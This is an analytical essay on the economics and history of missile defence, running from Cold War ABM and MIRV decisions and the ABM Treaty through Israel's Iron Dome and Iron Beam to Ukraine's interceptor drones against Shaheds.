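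The analysts were wrong about Tallinn, which was an anti-aircraft missile, later known as the SA-5. It was best suited to shooting down fast, high-altitude aircraft such as the B-70, a bomber whose production the United States had cancelled in 1961. The analysts had assumed that Soviet planners would not spend heavily on a defence that American tactics had already made outdated. Yet McNamara's own paper records that the Soviet Union had spent more than the United States on air defence for over a decade, while American commanders expected about 85 per cent of their bombers to get through.

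The mistake mattered because American planners were preparing for the largest defence the Soviet Union might build. McNamara told President Lyndon Johnson to assume that some anti-missile system would protect the major Soviet cities by the early 1970s. His worst case was 7,200 Soviet interceptors in 1974, more than a hundred times the number that stood around Moscow. As a hedge against it, he won money for two new missiles with several warheads each, the land-based Minuteman III and the submarine-launched Poseidon. Two decades later, in *Long Road to Reykjavik*, McNamara called the assumption that the Moscow system would spread across the country reasonable "but perhaps incorrect".

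### How several warheads defeat one interceptor each

A *multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle* (MIRV) is one of several warheads that a single missile releases on separate paths. The missile's last stage changes course slightly between releases, so the warheads can hit targets far apart. The older Polaris A-3 submarine missile carried three warheads, but they fell around the same target, and one nuclear interceptor exploding in space might destroy them all. Once the warheads are far enough apart, each needs its own interceptor.

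The defender in the earlier example has 200 interceptors, each with a 0.7 probability of hitting. Against 100 missiles with one warhead each, the defender can fire twice at every warhead, and 9 get through. If the attacker fits three warheads to each missile, 300 arrive. The defender can fire once at 200 of them and stops 140, so 160 get through, including the 100 it could not fire at. With ten warheads on each missile, 860 get through. To keep firing twice at every warhead, the defender would need 600 interceptors against the three-warhead missiles and 2,000 against the ten-warhead ones, although the attacker still has only 100 missiles.

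The cost-exchange ratio moves the same way. Suppose that a missile with one warhead costs $10 million, each further warhead costs $1 million, and the defender fires two $2 million interceptors at every warhead.

| Warheads on each missile | Cost to the attacker | Cost to the defender | Cost-exchange ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 million | $4 million | 0.4 |
| 3 | $12 million | $12 million | 1.0 |
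| 10 | $19 million | $40 million | 2.1 |

The next warhead alone costs the attacker $1 million and costs the defender $4 million to counter, a ratio of 4, which is worse for the defender than any of these. The attacker buys the rocket once and then adds warheads cheaply, while the defender pays the full price every time. A defender could avoid this by destroying the missile before it released its warheads, but in the 1960s no weapon could reach a missile so soon after launch.

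MIRV also gave an advantage to whichever side fired first. When missiles carry one warhead each, an attacker uses at least one missile for each one it destroys in a silo. If each missile carries ten warheads and the attacker aims two at each silo, one missile can destroy as many as five. Missile defences would have added to that advantage. In McNamara's worst case, a Soviet first strike in 1974 would have left 90 of the 1,000 Minuteman missiles working, and their warheads would have faced thousands of Soviet interceptors. American submarines would have survived, so he was not more alarmed. George Rathjens of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), a former disarmament official, argued in Time's *The ABM* that deploying MIRV and anti-missile systems together would upset the nuclear balance.

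### Warheads before and after MIRV

The United States had 1,054 ICBMs and 656 submarine-launched missiles in the late 1960s, so it could aim at about 1,710 targets with missiles. It kept the same number of launchers. By the late 1970s, 550 of the ICBMs carried three warheads each and 496 of the submarine missiles carried about ten, which brought the total to roughly 7,300. Published estimates of all strategic warheads, including those on bombers, show a similar rise. They vary with the assumptions about how many weapons each bomber carried, but a widely reproduced set gives these approximate figures:

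| Year | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 3,900 | 1,800 |
| 1976 | 9,400 | 3,200 |
| 1982 | 11,000 | 8,000 |

The United States deployed its first MIRVs in 1970. The Soviet Union followed on land in 1974–75 and at sea in 1978. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Rise and Semi-Fall of MIRV*, each country had about 2,200 warheads on its ICBMs in 1975, and over the next five years the Soviet number more than doubled while the American number stayed the same.

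### McNamara's case against a heavy defence

In 1966 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, wanted to deploy Nike-X. Congress had voted money to prepare for production, and the Soviet Union was already building its own defence around Moscow. McNamara wrote his paper to persuade Johnson to refuse a heavy system. His staff estimated that a Soviet first strike in 1976 would kill 100 million Americans if there were no defence. They estimated that, if the Soviet Union did nothing to counter the defence, a system costing about $10 billion would cut deaths to 15 million and one costing about $20 billion would cut them to 10 million.

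McNamara thought that assumption "most unrealistic". If the Soviet Union added 200 mobile missiles to beat the lighter system or 650 to beat the heavier one, the estimates rose to 90 million and 75 million. Its cost for doing so depended on how many deaths its leaders thought they had to threaten in retaliation to deter an American first strike:

| American deaths thought sufficient to deter | Soviet cost to offset each $1 of US defence | Cost-exchange ratio |
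|---|---|---|
| 22 million | $0.25 | 4 |
| 33 million | $0.50 | 2 |
| 44 million | $1.00 | 1 |
| 55 million | $1.25 | 0.8 |
| 66 million | $1.67 | 0.6 |

By McNamara's own figures, defence was cheaper than attack if Soviet leaders insisted on being able to kill 55 million Americans or more. He expected them to pay anyway, because he believed they wanted to deter an American attack as much as he wanted to deter theirs. The estimates also imply that the heavier defence would have saved 25 million lives even after the Soviet response. McNamara did not consider this a meaningful gain, since 75 million people would still have died, but a government that expected war might have.

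He was more favourable to a light system, costing about $4 billion, to stop an accidental launch or a small Chinese attack. He estimated that it would cut American deaths from an attack by 75 Chinese missiles from 10 million to 1 million. A defence that would fail against a large attacker can therefore still work against a small one, as long as the small attacker does not add decoys or more missiles.

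Johnson first tried to negotiate. When he met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, McNamara explained why missile defences were destabilising. The National Security Archive (2021), a research institute at George Washington University, describes Kosygin as bemused. Bernard Gwertzman (1967) wrote in the newspaper article *U.S. to Build Missile Defense But Still Wants Arms Controls* that Kosygin saw nothing provocative in the Moscow system.

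On 18 September 1967 McNamara made the argument publicly in a speech in San Francisco. He said the United States had more than 2,200 nuclear weapons on alert, and 400 of them could kill over a third of the Soviet population. He argued that an enemy could defeat any feasible defence by sending more warheads, real or dummy, than there were interceptors. If the United States built a heavy system, the Soviet Union would have a strong motive to add enough missiles to cancel it. He also stated this as a general law, saying that even "realistically potential actions" on one side "necessarily trigger reactions on the other side" (reprinted in Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction*, 2014).

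At the end of the same speech, McNamara announced that the United States would build an anti-missile system. The system, called Sentinel, was a thin, $5 billion defence, officially aimed at China. In *The Decision to Deploy the ABM* (1972), Morton Halperin, who had worked for McNamara at the Pentagon, called the speech the most puzzling event of the affair and looked for an explanation in domestic politics. Congress and the Joint Chiefs wanted to match the Soviet deployment, and Johnson could not hold them off once the Soviet Union had declined to set a date for talks. The Soviet defence led to an American one largely through pressure in Congress, and McNamara's theory had little to do with the decision.

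Sentinel lasted 18 months. People who lived near the proposed sites objected to having nuclear interceptors outside their cities, and in March 1969 President Richard Nixon replaced it with Safeguard, which used the same missiles and radars mainly to protect ICBM silos. Silos are easier to defend than cities, because a country that saves only some of its silos can still retaliate, while a single warhead can destroy much of a city. The scientists who opposed Safeguard pointed out that the Soviet Union could disable the whole system by destroying its few large, fragile radars, and that this would cost less than the United States had spent on the defence. The Senate approved the first phase in August 1969 by a single vote.

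### Rathjens, Wohlstetter and the argument over reactions

Rathjens's *The Dynamics of the Arms Race*, published in Scientific American in 1969, is the best-known statement of the action-reaction theory. He argued that uncertainty causes the cycle. Because a new weapon takes years to build, each government has to respond to what its rival might have by the time its own weapon is ready, and it errs on the side of caution. Its response is therefore often early and too large, which gives the rival a real threat to answer. Tallinn was one of his examples. To break the cycle, he wanted both governments to reduce uncertainty about intentions and capabilities.

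In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), Albert Wohlstetter, a nuclear strategist at the University of Chicago, tested the theory against 51 long-range predictions of Soviet missile and bomber numbers that US defence secretaries had given Congress between 1962 and 1971. If American officials habitually assumed the worst, their predictions should have been too high, but the middle of the predicted range exceeded the true number in only 2 of the 51 cases, and the top in only 9. For ICBMs, the middle estimate averaged 67 per cent of what the Soviet Union eventually built. He also calculated that American spending on strategic forces had been falling since the start of the 1960s, whereas an arms race would be expected to raise it.

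Wohlstetter also objected to the word "necessarily". A government that expects a large threat may decide that answering it isn't worth the money, as McNamara did when he rejected a heavy defence because the Soviet Union could overwhelm it. A government can also spend heavily because it underestimates a threat. *Rivals, But No "Race"* (1974), the second part of Wohlstetter's article, gives the American air defences of the 1950s as an example. The studies behind them assumed that the Soviet Union would have no ICBMs before the late 1960s. Wohlstetter wrote that the theory becomes a "portentous tautology" if "reaction" also covers doing less or doing nothing.

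Wohlstetter's figures are strong evidence against the claim that Americans always exaggerated Soviet strength, but they cover missile launchers and bombers and leave out interceptors, where the exaggeration did occur. The Soviet Union never came close to building the 7,200 interceptors in McNamara's worst case. Falling budgets are also compatible with a race in warheads, since the United States roughly quadrupled the warheads on its missiles while spending less. Rathjens's account fits American planning against Soviet defences, and Wohlstetter's fits American forecasts of Soviet missiles.

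### Why the United States built MIRV

The political scientist Ted Greenwood found in *Making the MIRV* (1975) that several groups wanted MIRV for different reasons, though it is often treated as the American answer to Galosh. Milton Leitenberg's *The Origin of MIRV* collects testimony that supports him. John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, told senators in 1968 that the idea arose in 1961–62, when planners found that they had more targets than Minuteman missiles. In March 1969 the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, said that Congress had funded research on MIRV before anyone knew that the Soviet Union was deploying Galosh.

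Laird had a reason to say so, because he was asking Congress to pay for Safeguard and his opponents argued that missile defences cause the other side to add warheads. According to Krepon's *Why MIRV?*, Foster himself gave a second explanation in 1969, describing MIRV as a hedge against Soviet defences around cities. But the dates mostly support Laird and Foster's account of MIRV's origin. In 1962 the Air Force was already developing the warhead that Minuteman III would carry, although not yet with separate aiming. Soviet defences did influence the Navy's programme. In November 1963 the Pentagon authorised the Navy to design a successor to Polaris that could get through to defended cities. A year later it told the Navy to add MIRV and better guidance, partly to hit hardened military targets.

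Not all the armed services were eager for MIRV. Drawing on Greenwood, Brendan Green and Austin Long show in Krepon, Wheeler and Mason's *The Lure and Pitfalls of MIRVs* (2016) that Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and ICBMs, disliked replacing one large warhead with several small ones. The Air Force wanted more missiles, and accepted MIRV only when it was clear it would not get them. MIRV gave McNamara a way to refuse both the extra missiles and the heavy missile defence that the Joint Chiefs wanted.

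The best test of the American motive came in 1972, when the two governments agreed to limit missile defences. If Galosh had been the main reason for MIRV, the United States could then have stopped deploying it, but it continued. The Soviet programme does not fit the theory that interceptors cause multiple warheads either, because the United States had no effective defence to overcome when Soviet MIRVs entered service. Alexey Arbatov and Vladimir Dvorkin, two Russian contributors to Krepon and colleagues' book, rank first among the Soviet reasons the wish to match the American lead in MIRV, which was an attack weapon rather than a defence.

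Herbert York, a former Pentagon research chief, doubted that anyone could have prevented MIRV, because engineers were developing similar technology to release several satellites from one rocket. Leitenberg disagreed, noting that the Soviet Union had released a second vehicle from an orbiting satellite in the early 1960s without building MIRVs at that time. He concluded that the technology made MIRV possible, but that people built it because they wanted to hit more targets.

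### Chevaline, Britain's answer to the Moscow system

Britain's response to Galosh is easier to trace because Britain had few missiles and judged them largely against one target. It could count on having only one of its four Polaris submarines at sea, and planners wanted that submarine to be able to destroy Moscow even if Britain fought alone. The submarine carried 16 missiles, each with three warheads that came down close together. The 64 launchers around Moscow gave the defence four interceptors for each of those missiles. Britain did not have hundreds of warheads to spare for Moscow, as the United States did.

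The British programme, Chevaline, relied on decoys. Engineers removed one of each missile's three warheads, hardened the other two against the radiation from a nuclear interceptor, and used the space for decoys and a manoeuvring carrier that spread out the warheads and decoys. Suppose each missile presented 20 objects that Soviet radars could not tell apart. The 16 missiles would then present 320 objects, including 32 real warheads. If 100 perfect interceptors each destroyed one object, they would hit only 10 real warheads on average, letting 22 through. Without decoys, 100 such interceptors could have stopped all 48 of the original warheads.

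Britain developed the Chevaline decoys in response to the Soviet missile defence around Moscow. Some officials also wanted to keep the weapon designers at Aldermaston, Britain's nuclear laboratory, in work, but Britain would have had little use for the decoys without the Moscow system. Governments of both parties kept the programme secret until January 1980, when the defence secretary, Francis Pym, told Parliament that it would cost about £1 billion. Chevaline entered service in 1982, 18 years after the Soviet Union paraded its Galosh interceptor. By then Soviet engineers were rebuilding the Moscow system with a fast, short-range interceptor comparable to Sprint.

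### The ABM Treaty

Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty on 26 May 1972. Each country promised not to defend its whole territory, but could have two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of ICBMs, with no more than 100 interceptor launchers at each. The treaty also restricted radars, because large radars take years to build and a country that already had them could add interceptors quickly. It banned the development and testing of anti-missile systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. Each side would use satellites to check that the other was complying, and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. In 1974 the two governments cut the allowance to one site each. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

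In accepting a limit on missile defences, the American government gave up a system it might not have been able to build. Safeguard had survived in the Senate by one vote, Congress refused to pay for a site around Washington, and by 1972 few American officials thought that existing technology could protect cities against a heavy Soviet attack. The Soviet Union had changed its position since Glassboro. By the end of the 1960s it had nearly caught up in numbers of missiles, and South Asian Voices' *SAV Review Series* describes growing unease among its leaders about the American MIRV and missile-defence programmes. A limit would stop a competition in which the United States had better radars and computers, and would let the Soviet Union keep the system it had built around Moscow. The United States completed one Safeguard site, in North Dakota, but soon shut it down because it judged that the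 site had little military value by itself.

The treaty probably prevented a race in interceptors. It had much less effect on attack weapons, where the National Security Archive judges that it may have slightly reduced competition. The two sides' combined strategic warheads rose from about 5,700 in 1970 to 19,000 in 1982, while each side had at most one interceptor site to overcome. A companion agreement on offensive weapons limited launchers but not warheads, so a government that wanted more weapons had a strong incentive to put more warheads on each missile.

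### Nitze's test

The growth in Soviet warheads then revived American interest in defence. By the late 1970s some Americans feared a "window of vulnerability" in which a Soviet first strike could destroy American ICBMs. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) connects that fear to two new American missiles, the MX and Trident II, and eventually to the Strategic Defense Initiative, the programme that President Ronald Reagan announced in March 1983 to defend the whole country against missiles.

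Paul Nitze, Reagan's adviser on arms control, set out the conditions for building such a defence in a speech in Philadelphia in February 1985. It had to be survivable, and adding to it had to cost less than the extra offence needed to beat it. Congress wrote both conditions into law later that year.

Survivability matters because an attacker can get past a fragile defence by destroying it first, as critics of Safeguard's radars had argued. A fragile defence also harms crisis stability because it gives an enemy a reason to strike early.

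Nitze's cost condition applies to each added weapon, so the average cost of the whole system can be misleading. In the earlier example with ten warheads on each missile, the defender spent about twice as much as the attacker overall but four times as much on each added warhead. With two interceptors fired at each warhead, an interceptor would have to cost less than $500,000, a quarter of its assumed price, to pass the test. If the attacker could add a convincing decoy for $100,000, the limit would fall to $50,000. The interceptor would have passed easily when each missile carried one warhead, because the attacker had to buy a new $10 million missile to add another. A defence can therefore pass the test when a government orders it but fail by the time it is ready, because the attacker has found a cheaper way to add targets.

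## Iron Dome and the rockets from Gaza

Iron Dome, Israel's defence against short-range rockets, would fail Nitze's cost test, because one interceptor costs perhaps a hundred times as much as the simplest rocket it destroys, but Israel has relied on it since 2011. The government began a crash programme to build it after Hezbollah, the Iranian-backed armed movement in Lebanon, fired thousands of rockets at northern Israel in 2006, according to *Future Challenges for Israel's Iron Dome Rocket Defenses*, a University of Maryland paper. The first battery entered service in March 2011 and shot down its first rocket on 7 April. By then Hamas, the movement that ruled Gaza, and smaller groups such as Palestinian Islamic Jihad had been firing rockets into Israel for ten years.

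### How the system saves interceptors

A battery has a radar, a control centre and three or four launchers. Each launcher holds up to 20 interceptor missiles, called Tamirs, so a battery can fire 60 to 80 before it has to reload. A Tamir finds the rocket with its own radar and explodes close by, spraying it with fragments, according to The War Zone's *Continuous Mass Rocket Attacks Pose New Challenges For Israel’s Iron Dome System* (2021).

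Gaza's rockets have no guidance, so once the engine burns out, software in the control centre can calculate within seconds where a rocket will land. If it will land on open ground, the battery does not fire. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2019) credits this software with most of Iron Dome's success.

The saving depends on how accurate the rockets are. Michael Armstrong, the operations researcher who added chance to the salvo model, wrote in The Conversation in May 2021 (*Gaza’s enhanced rocket technology challenges Israel’s defences*) that 18 per cent of the rockets arriving over Israel in 2014 had threatened populated areas, against about 50 per cent in 2021. The War Zone prices a basic Qassam rocket at $500–600 and a Tamir at $40,000–100,000. Suppose that a rocket costs $600, a Tamir costs $60,000, and the battery fires one Tamir at each rocket it engages. A salvo of 100 rockets then costs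 the attacker $60,000.

| Share of rockets engaged | Cost to Israel of 100 rockets | Cost-exchange ratio | Rockets a battery with 80 Tamirs can face |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | $6 million | 100 | 80 |
| 50% (2021) | $3 million | 50 | 160 |
| 18% (2014) | $1.1 million | 18 | 444 |

Crews sometimes fire two Tamirs at one target, which doubles the cost ratio and halves the number of rockets a battery can engage. Even at its best, the ratio favours the attacker. But in 2014, ignoring rockets that would land harmlessly made the defence more than five times cheaper and its supply of interceptors last more than five times longer. More accurate weapons take that advantage away. A Shahed steers by satellite to a target its crew has chosen, so a defender could safely ignore few of them.

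### Larger salvos, 2012–2021

Rumley and Zilber (2021), in *A Military Assessment of the Israel-Hamas Conflict*, compared the rate of fire in the major rounds of fighting. Binnie (2019), writing for the defence publisher Jane's, gave figures for a shorter round in May 2019. The interception rates come from the Israeli military.

| Fighting | Rockets fired | Length | Rockets per day | Claimed interception rate |
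|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 650 | 22 days | 30 | No Iron Dome |
| November 2012 | 1,500 | 8 days | 190 | 85% |
| July–August 2014 | 4,500 (with mortar shells) | 50 days | 90 | 90% |
| May 2019 | 690 | 2 days | 345 | 86% |
| May 2021 | 4,300 | 11 days | 390 | 90% |

Both sides adapted between rounds of fighting. Israel had five batteries by the end of the 2012 fighting and ten during the 2014 war, and it kept improving the software. In 2021 the Gaza groups launched dozens of rockets at one target from several places at once, and as many as 137 within five minutes. They fired repeatedly at Tel Aviv, more than 55 kilometres away. The War Zone also mentions reports of very low trajectories, which would give the radar less time, and at least one salvo aimed at an Iron Dome battery. Armstrong thought that salvo was a waste, because the rockets were too inaccurate to hit the battery.

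The Gaza groups were already building bigger, longer-range rockets before 2011, so not all of this was a reaction to Iron Dome. The large salvos are better evidence of a reaction, because they were meant to exploit the defence's failure rate, according to *Israel’s Iron Dome put to test by large-scale Gaza rocket attacks* (2021), a Reuters report in the South China Morning Post.

Rumley and Zilber judged that the salvos had only limited success, because Israel still intercepted 90 per cent. But protection can worsen even at a steady interception rate, because more rockets get through if more of those arriving threaten cities. Armstrong calculated that one Israeli died for every 206 rockets that arrived in the first four days, compared with one for every 1,429 in 2014 and one for every 204 in 2008, before Iron Dome. Such small numbers of deaths depend heavily on luck, though injuries had also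 returned to roughly the 2008 rate.

### 7 October 2023

Hamas fired 3,700 rockets in the first four hours of its attack on 7 October 2023, 1,400 of them in the first 20 minutes, while thousands of its fighters broke through the border fence. These figures come from an Israeli military inquiry, which Channel 12 reported and JNS's *IDF report highlights failure of air-defense system on Oct. 7* summarised. Hamas aimed much of the fire at air bases and border posts, apparently to keep aircraft on the ground, according to JNS's *How Hamas tried to pin down the Israeli Air Force*.

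Many batteries ran out of Tamirs, and others malfunctioned in the first minutes and fired nothing. Hamas fighters on the roads then stopped crews from reloading, killing an officer and two soldiers who tried. *Israel's Iron Dome system overwhelmed on October 7, inquiry reveals* (Tollast, 2025) reports that the inquiry found reloading was the critical failure. Earlier rounds had tested whether Iron Dome could cope with more rockets in less time. On 7 October Hamas added a ground assault that cut the batteries off from their supplies.

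Channel 12 reported that about half the rockets on 7 October got past the defence, but this is hard to compare with the usual 90 per cent interception rate. In the first week of the 2021 fighting, Iron Dome intercepted 1,210 of about 3,100 rockets fired, or 39 per cent, because it ignored most of the rest. If the reported half is a share of all rockets fired, the batteries intercepted a larger share than in 2021, which seems unlikely given that they ran out of missiles. That shortage is clearer evidence of failure than the percentage.

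Rockets killed 14 of the roughly 1,200 people who died that day. The sirens had sounded in time for most people to reach shelter, but seven of the 14 lived in Bedouin communities that had no shelters.

### How many rockets did it stop?

Israel's 90 per cent interception rate for Iron Dome covers only the rockets that the batteries fired at, as Janes explained in 2021. The military has not published the evidence for each interception, so outsiders have had to estimate the rate in other ways.

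Theodore Postol, a missile-defence specialist at MIT, worked from photographs of smoke trails in *Iron Dome* (2014). He argued that a Tamir has to meet a rocket almost head-on to destroy its warhead. The Tamir's fuse detects the rocket's nose with a laser, then waits a moment so that the fragments hit the warhead behind it. If the Tamir comes from the side or from behind, the fuse can't locate the warhead. The fragments may then puncture the empty motor while the warhead falls and explodes.

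In Postol's pictures from November 2012, at most 20 per cent of the trails suggested a head-on approach. He gave those a 30 to 60 per cent chance of success and the others none, which put the overall rate between 6 and 12 per cent. He thought the true share of head-on approaches was lower, so he estimated the rate at 5 per cent or less. He credited sirens, shelters and the rockets' small warheads with keeping deaths low.

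Bellingcat's *Don't Doubt the Iron Dome* (2016) argues that the images show the Tamir's trail but not the rocket, so Postol had to infer the angle between them, and that most of the footage has no known source. The photographs were also not a random sample of interceptions, and Postol guessed the chance of success for a head-on approach. His point about warheads is sounder: an explosion beside a rocket does not prove that the Tamir destroyed the warhead, so the military may have counted some failures as successes. The police count also casts doubt on the military's figures for 2012. The military counted 421 interceptions and 58 hits on urban areas, or 88 per cent stopped, but Israeli police counted 109 hits, which would lower the rate to 79 per cent.

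Uzi Rubin, who once headed Israel's missile-defence organisation, defended Iron Dome in *Israel's Air and Missile Defense During the 2014 Gaza War* (2015). He found that deaths and damage claims per rocket had fallen steeply since the 2006 war in Lebanon, and he credited Iron Dome. But Israel had also spent hundreds of millions of dollars on shelters and warning systems in those years, and Hezbollah's rockets had carried bigger warheads on average than Gaza's.

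*The Effectiveness of Rocket Attacks and Defenses in Israel* (Armstrong, 2018) provides a way to separate these causes. A Tamir that destroys a warhead protects both people and buildings, while a shelter protects mainly people. If damage claims per rocket fall, interceptors probably explain it. If casualties per rocket fall further than claims, shelters and sirens probably explain the difference.

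He compared 2012 and 2014 with Israel's 2006 and 2008–09 wars, which it fought without Iron Dome. In 2008–09 Israelis filed 2.39 damage claims for each rocket that arrived. The warheads used in 2014 could damage an area about 18 per cent larger on average, so without interceptors he would have expected 2.39 × 1.18 = 2.82 claims per rocket. The actual figure was 1.16, or 59 per cent lower. Measured against 2006, the reduction was 75 per cent. The same method gave a reduction of between zero and 32 per cent for 2012. Shelters and sirens cut casualties in 2014 by a further 57 to 75 per cent.

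Armstrong's estimates for 2014 are lower than the military's 90 per cent, but both could be right, because his include rockets that fell where Israel had no battery. For 2012, he considered Postol's 5 per cent too low but thought Richard Lloyd's estimate of 30 to 40 per cent was plausible. Lloyd, another critic, had used similar images. Armstrong's method is indirect and relies on Israeli government data, and its two baselines differ in region, enemy and type of rocket. Even so, it is the best of the public estimates because it compares the effects of interceptors and shelters instead of crediting only one of them. It suggests that Iron Dome did little in 2012 and a great deal in 2014.

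Armstrong also estimated that Israel's casualties in 2014 would have been about 8.8 times as high without shelters and sirens, 3 times as high without interceptors, and twice as high without attacks on rocket stocks in Gaza. Without any of these defences, they would have been about 53 times as high, or some 4,500 dead and wounded instead of 85. After subtracting the damage that interceptors averted, he found that they cost between $390,000 and $1.15 million for each casualty they prevented. The military operation in Gaza cost $19 million for each casualty it prevented, and it caused more Israeli casualties, mostly soldiers, than it prevented. Interceptors were therefore a much cheaper way to prevent casualties than the operation, even though each one costs far more than a $600 rocket.

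### Iron Beam

Iron Beam, a laser that Israel developed to work beside Iron Dome, is meant to solve the problems of cost and empty launchers by using electricity instead of missiles. It finds a target with a thermal camera and keeps the beam focused on it with adaptive optics, which correct for the way air distorts light (Business Standard's *A laser dome* (2026)). Its range is up to about 10 kilometres, and each shot should cost a few shekels, or about a dollar (Zomer (2026), *Iron Beam delivered to IDF, but ‘game-changing’ laser shield remains offline*).

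A laser can still be overwhelmed because it attacks one target at a time. If each rocket took five seconds, one laser could stop 60 in five minutes. About 68 of the 137 rockets in the largest salvo of 2021 would have threatened populated areas, so some would have got through even if all 68 had come within the laser's range. Cloud and dust also weaken the beam.

The Iron Beam laser has a short combat record. Versions of it shot down about 40 Hezbollah drones in the autumn of 2024, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel to expand Iron Beam use as laser system*. The Defence Ministry declared Iron Beam operational in September 2025 and delivered the first system to the military that December. Yet the military made little use of it in the war with Iran in early 2026, and the air force later explained it would need 14 batteries to make a significant difference. In late June Israel tested the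 laser together with Iron Dome, mainly against drones, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel tests Iron Beam, Iron Dome in joint defense drill*.

In August a senior defence official told Zomer that the military still had only one Iron Beam system and could not yet use it. The ministry had ordered no more. Zomer suggested that money was one reason, since each shot is cheap but the systems are expensive and Israel would need many of them to cover the country. By November Israel was building more, and officials expected lasers to play a larger part by the end of the year. Some of The Jerusalem Post's sources thought Iron Beam could still take years to overtake Iron Dome as the main short-range defence.

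### A rich defender and a poor attacker

Israel sustained Iron Dome for a decade even though its interceptors cost far more than the rockets they destroyed, largely because Israel and the United States were so much richer than the attackers. The United States budgeted $225 million to restock Tamir interceptors after the 2014 war alone. The War Zone puts Iran's total support for the Gaza groups at about $100 million a year for most of the 2010s. Israel could also bomb rocket workshops and send troops into Gaza with little fear of a comparable reply.

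Between equal states, the cost ratio would matter much more. If an enemy spent $225 million on $600 rockets, it could buy 375,000 of them, while Israel could buy only 3,750 Tamirs for the same sum at $60,000 each. Even if only 18 per cent of the rockets threatened anything, Israel would have to stop 67,500, or 18 for every Tamir. An industrial state could also afford better guidance, so Israel could ignore fewer of its rockets.

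Iron Dome may have weakened one of Israel's reasons to invade Gaza. Armstrong's earlier model, as SpaceWar summarised it, implied that if the system worked as well as the military claimed, it made an invasion six to eight times less valuable as a way of preventing rocket casualties. Israel invaded in 2014 anyway, partly to destroy tunnels, which interceptors could not defend against.

Hezbollah would have been a harder test. Before the war that began in October 2023, it was thought to have up to 150,000 rockets, about five times as many as Hamas, according to Tollast. Israeli planners had given it much of the attention they might have given to Gaza.

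## Ukraine: interceptor drones against propeller-driven Shaheds, 2022–2026

Ukraine lacks the advantages that let Israel tolerate a poor cost ratio. Russia is larger and richer than Ukraine, and Ukrainian crews can ignore few of the drones it sends. Russia launched its first Shaheds in September 2022, and Ukraine shot down about 220 in the first two months, according to *Russia Sends Hundreds of Drones and Missiles at Ukraine a Day* from UNITED24 Media, an outlet run by the Ukrainian government. Russia soon built its own version, the propeller-driven Geran-2, and relied mainly on it until the summer of 2026, when it shifted much of its production to jet-powered models.

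### Guns, jamming and the Russian changes

The first Shaheds were crude. Colonel Yurii Cherevashenko, who oversees the Ukrainian Air Force's interceptor drones, says in C-UAS Hub's *Ukrainian interceptor drones now down 30% of Russian air targets* that the Shaheds of 2022 simply flew to their coordinates. RUSI's *Russia's New Cruise Missiles and the Rapid Iteration Trap* links Russia's interest in Shaheds to its slow production of cruise missiles.

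Ukraine used jammers and machine guns on pickup trucks against Shaheds and, where those failed, aircraft and expensive missiles. For a long time most Shaheds flew below one kilometre, where the gun teams could hit them, according to the 7th Air Assault Corps' *50% More Shahed Drones Shot Down in the Corps' Area of Responsibility* (2025). Russian crews then sent many of them higher, out of the guns' reach, while others still flew low to avoid radar.

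Russia also made the drones harder to jam. An ordinary satellite receiver has one antenna, and a strong false signal drowns out the real one. Later Gerans have an array of 16 small antennas. The drone's electronics compare what each antenna receives and can cancel signals from a jammer's direction, in principle for up to 15 jammers at once. Many of these antennas come from China.

Mesh radio links came next, with each drone passing signals on to its neighbours. Cherevashenko told Reuters that such networks can stretch over 120 kilometres and help the drones to defeat jamming. If a drone carries a camera and a modem, an operator in Russia can also change its course late in its flight. A raid that uses these links is not necessarily a swarm, because an operator can still steer the drones.

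Decoys made up about 40 per cent of launches in late 2025 and about a third in spring 2026. They are foam and plywood aircraft, such as the Gerbera, that look enough like a Shahed on radar to draw fire.

The number of launches mattered as much as technology. Kyle Glen of the Centre for Information Resilience, which monitors the campaign, told the Kyiv Independent that monthly launches rose from about 400 in mid-2024 to 700, then 1,300 and eventually 2,500. They passed 6,000 in July 2025. The share that Ukraine stopped fell from 97 per cent in February 2025 to 81 per cent in October.

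Euromaidan Press' *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%* (2026) blames better Russian guidance and routes that avoided known defences. It also blames Ukraine's shortage of radars, the little time crews had to train, and a rigid chain of command that delayed decisions.

### From racing drone to interceptor

Around 2024, Ukrainian engineers began adapting first-person-view (FPV) drones to hunt other drones. An FPV drone is a small aircraft that a pilot flies by watching video from its nose. Its frame and electric motors came from drone racing. Charities raised money for the first large purchases of interceptors, according to Gwara Media's *Interceptor drones destroyed over 1,500 Russian drones launched to attack Ukraine* (2026), and crews used them against other Russian drones before trying them on Shaheds.

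One of the best-known interceptor drones is the Sting, from the Ukrainian company Wild Hornets. RUSI dates the first recorded Shahed kill by an interceptor drone to May 2025, seven months after the Sting's first test. Reuters' *Inside Ukraine's drive to defeat the dreaded Shahed drone* (2026) puts the first kill slightly earlier in 2025.

Reuters spent a night with a four-man crew near Kharkiv. An interception begins when a Shahed appears as a dot on the radar screen in the back of their van. The crew has a few minutes before it flies out of range. They launch an interceptor and steer it towards the dot until the pilot can see the Shahed through the interceptor's camera. The pilot then steers the final approach by hand, flying at the Shahed and detonating the charge.

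The interceptor's weak point is its camera. The crew's commander, Borys, described a night when they launched ten times without finding a single Shahed, and fog ended the mission that Reuters watched. Some newer interceptors can lock on to a target and follow it, but in most cases a pilot still flies the drone.

Whether an interceptor catches a Shahed often depends on their relative speed. If an early interceptor flew at 200 kilometres an hour, it would need four minutes to close a two-kilometre gap behind a Shahed flying at 170, and it would never catch one flying at 200. Russia increased the Shahed's speed by roughly this much in 2025, and the first successful interceptor became useless after four months, according to Taras Tymochko of Come Back Alive, a Ukrainian military charity.

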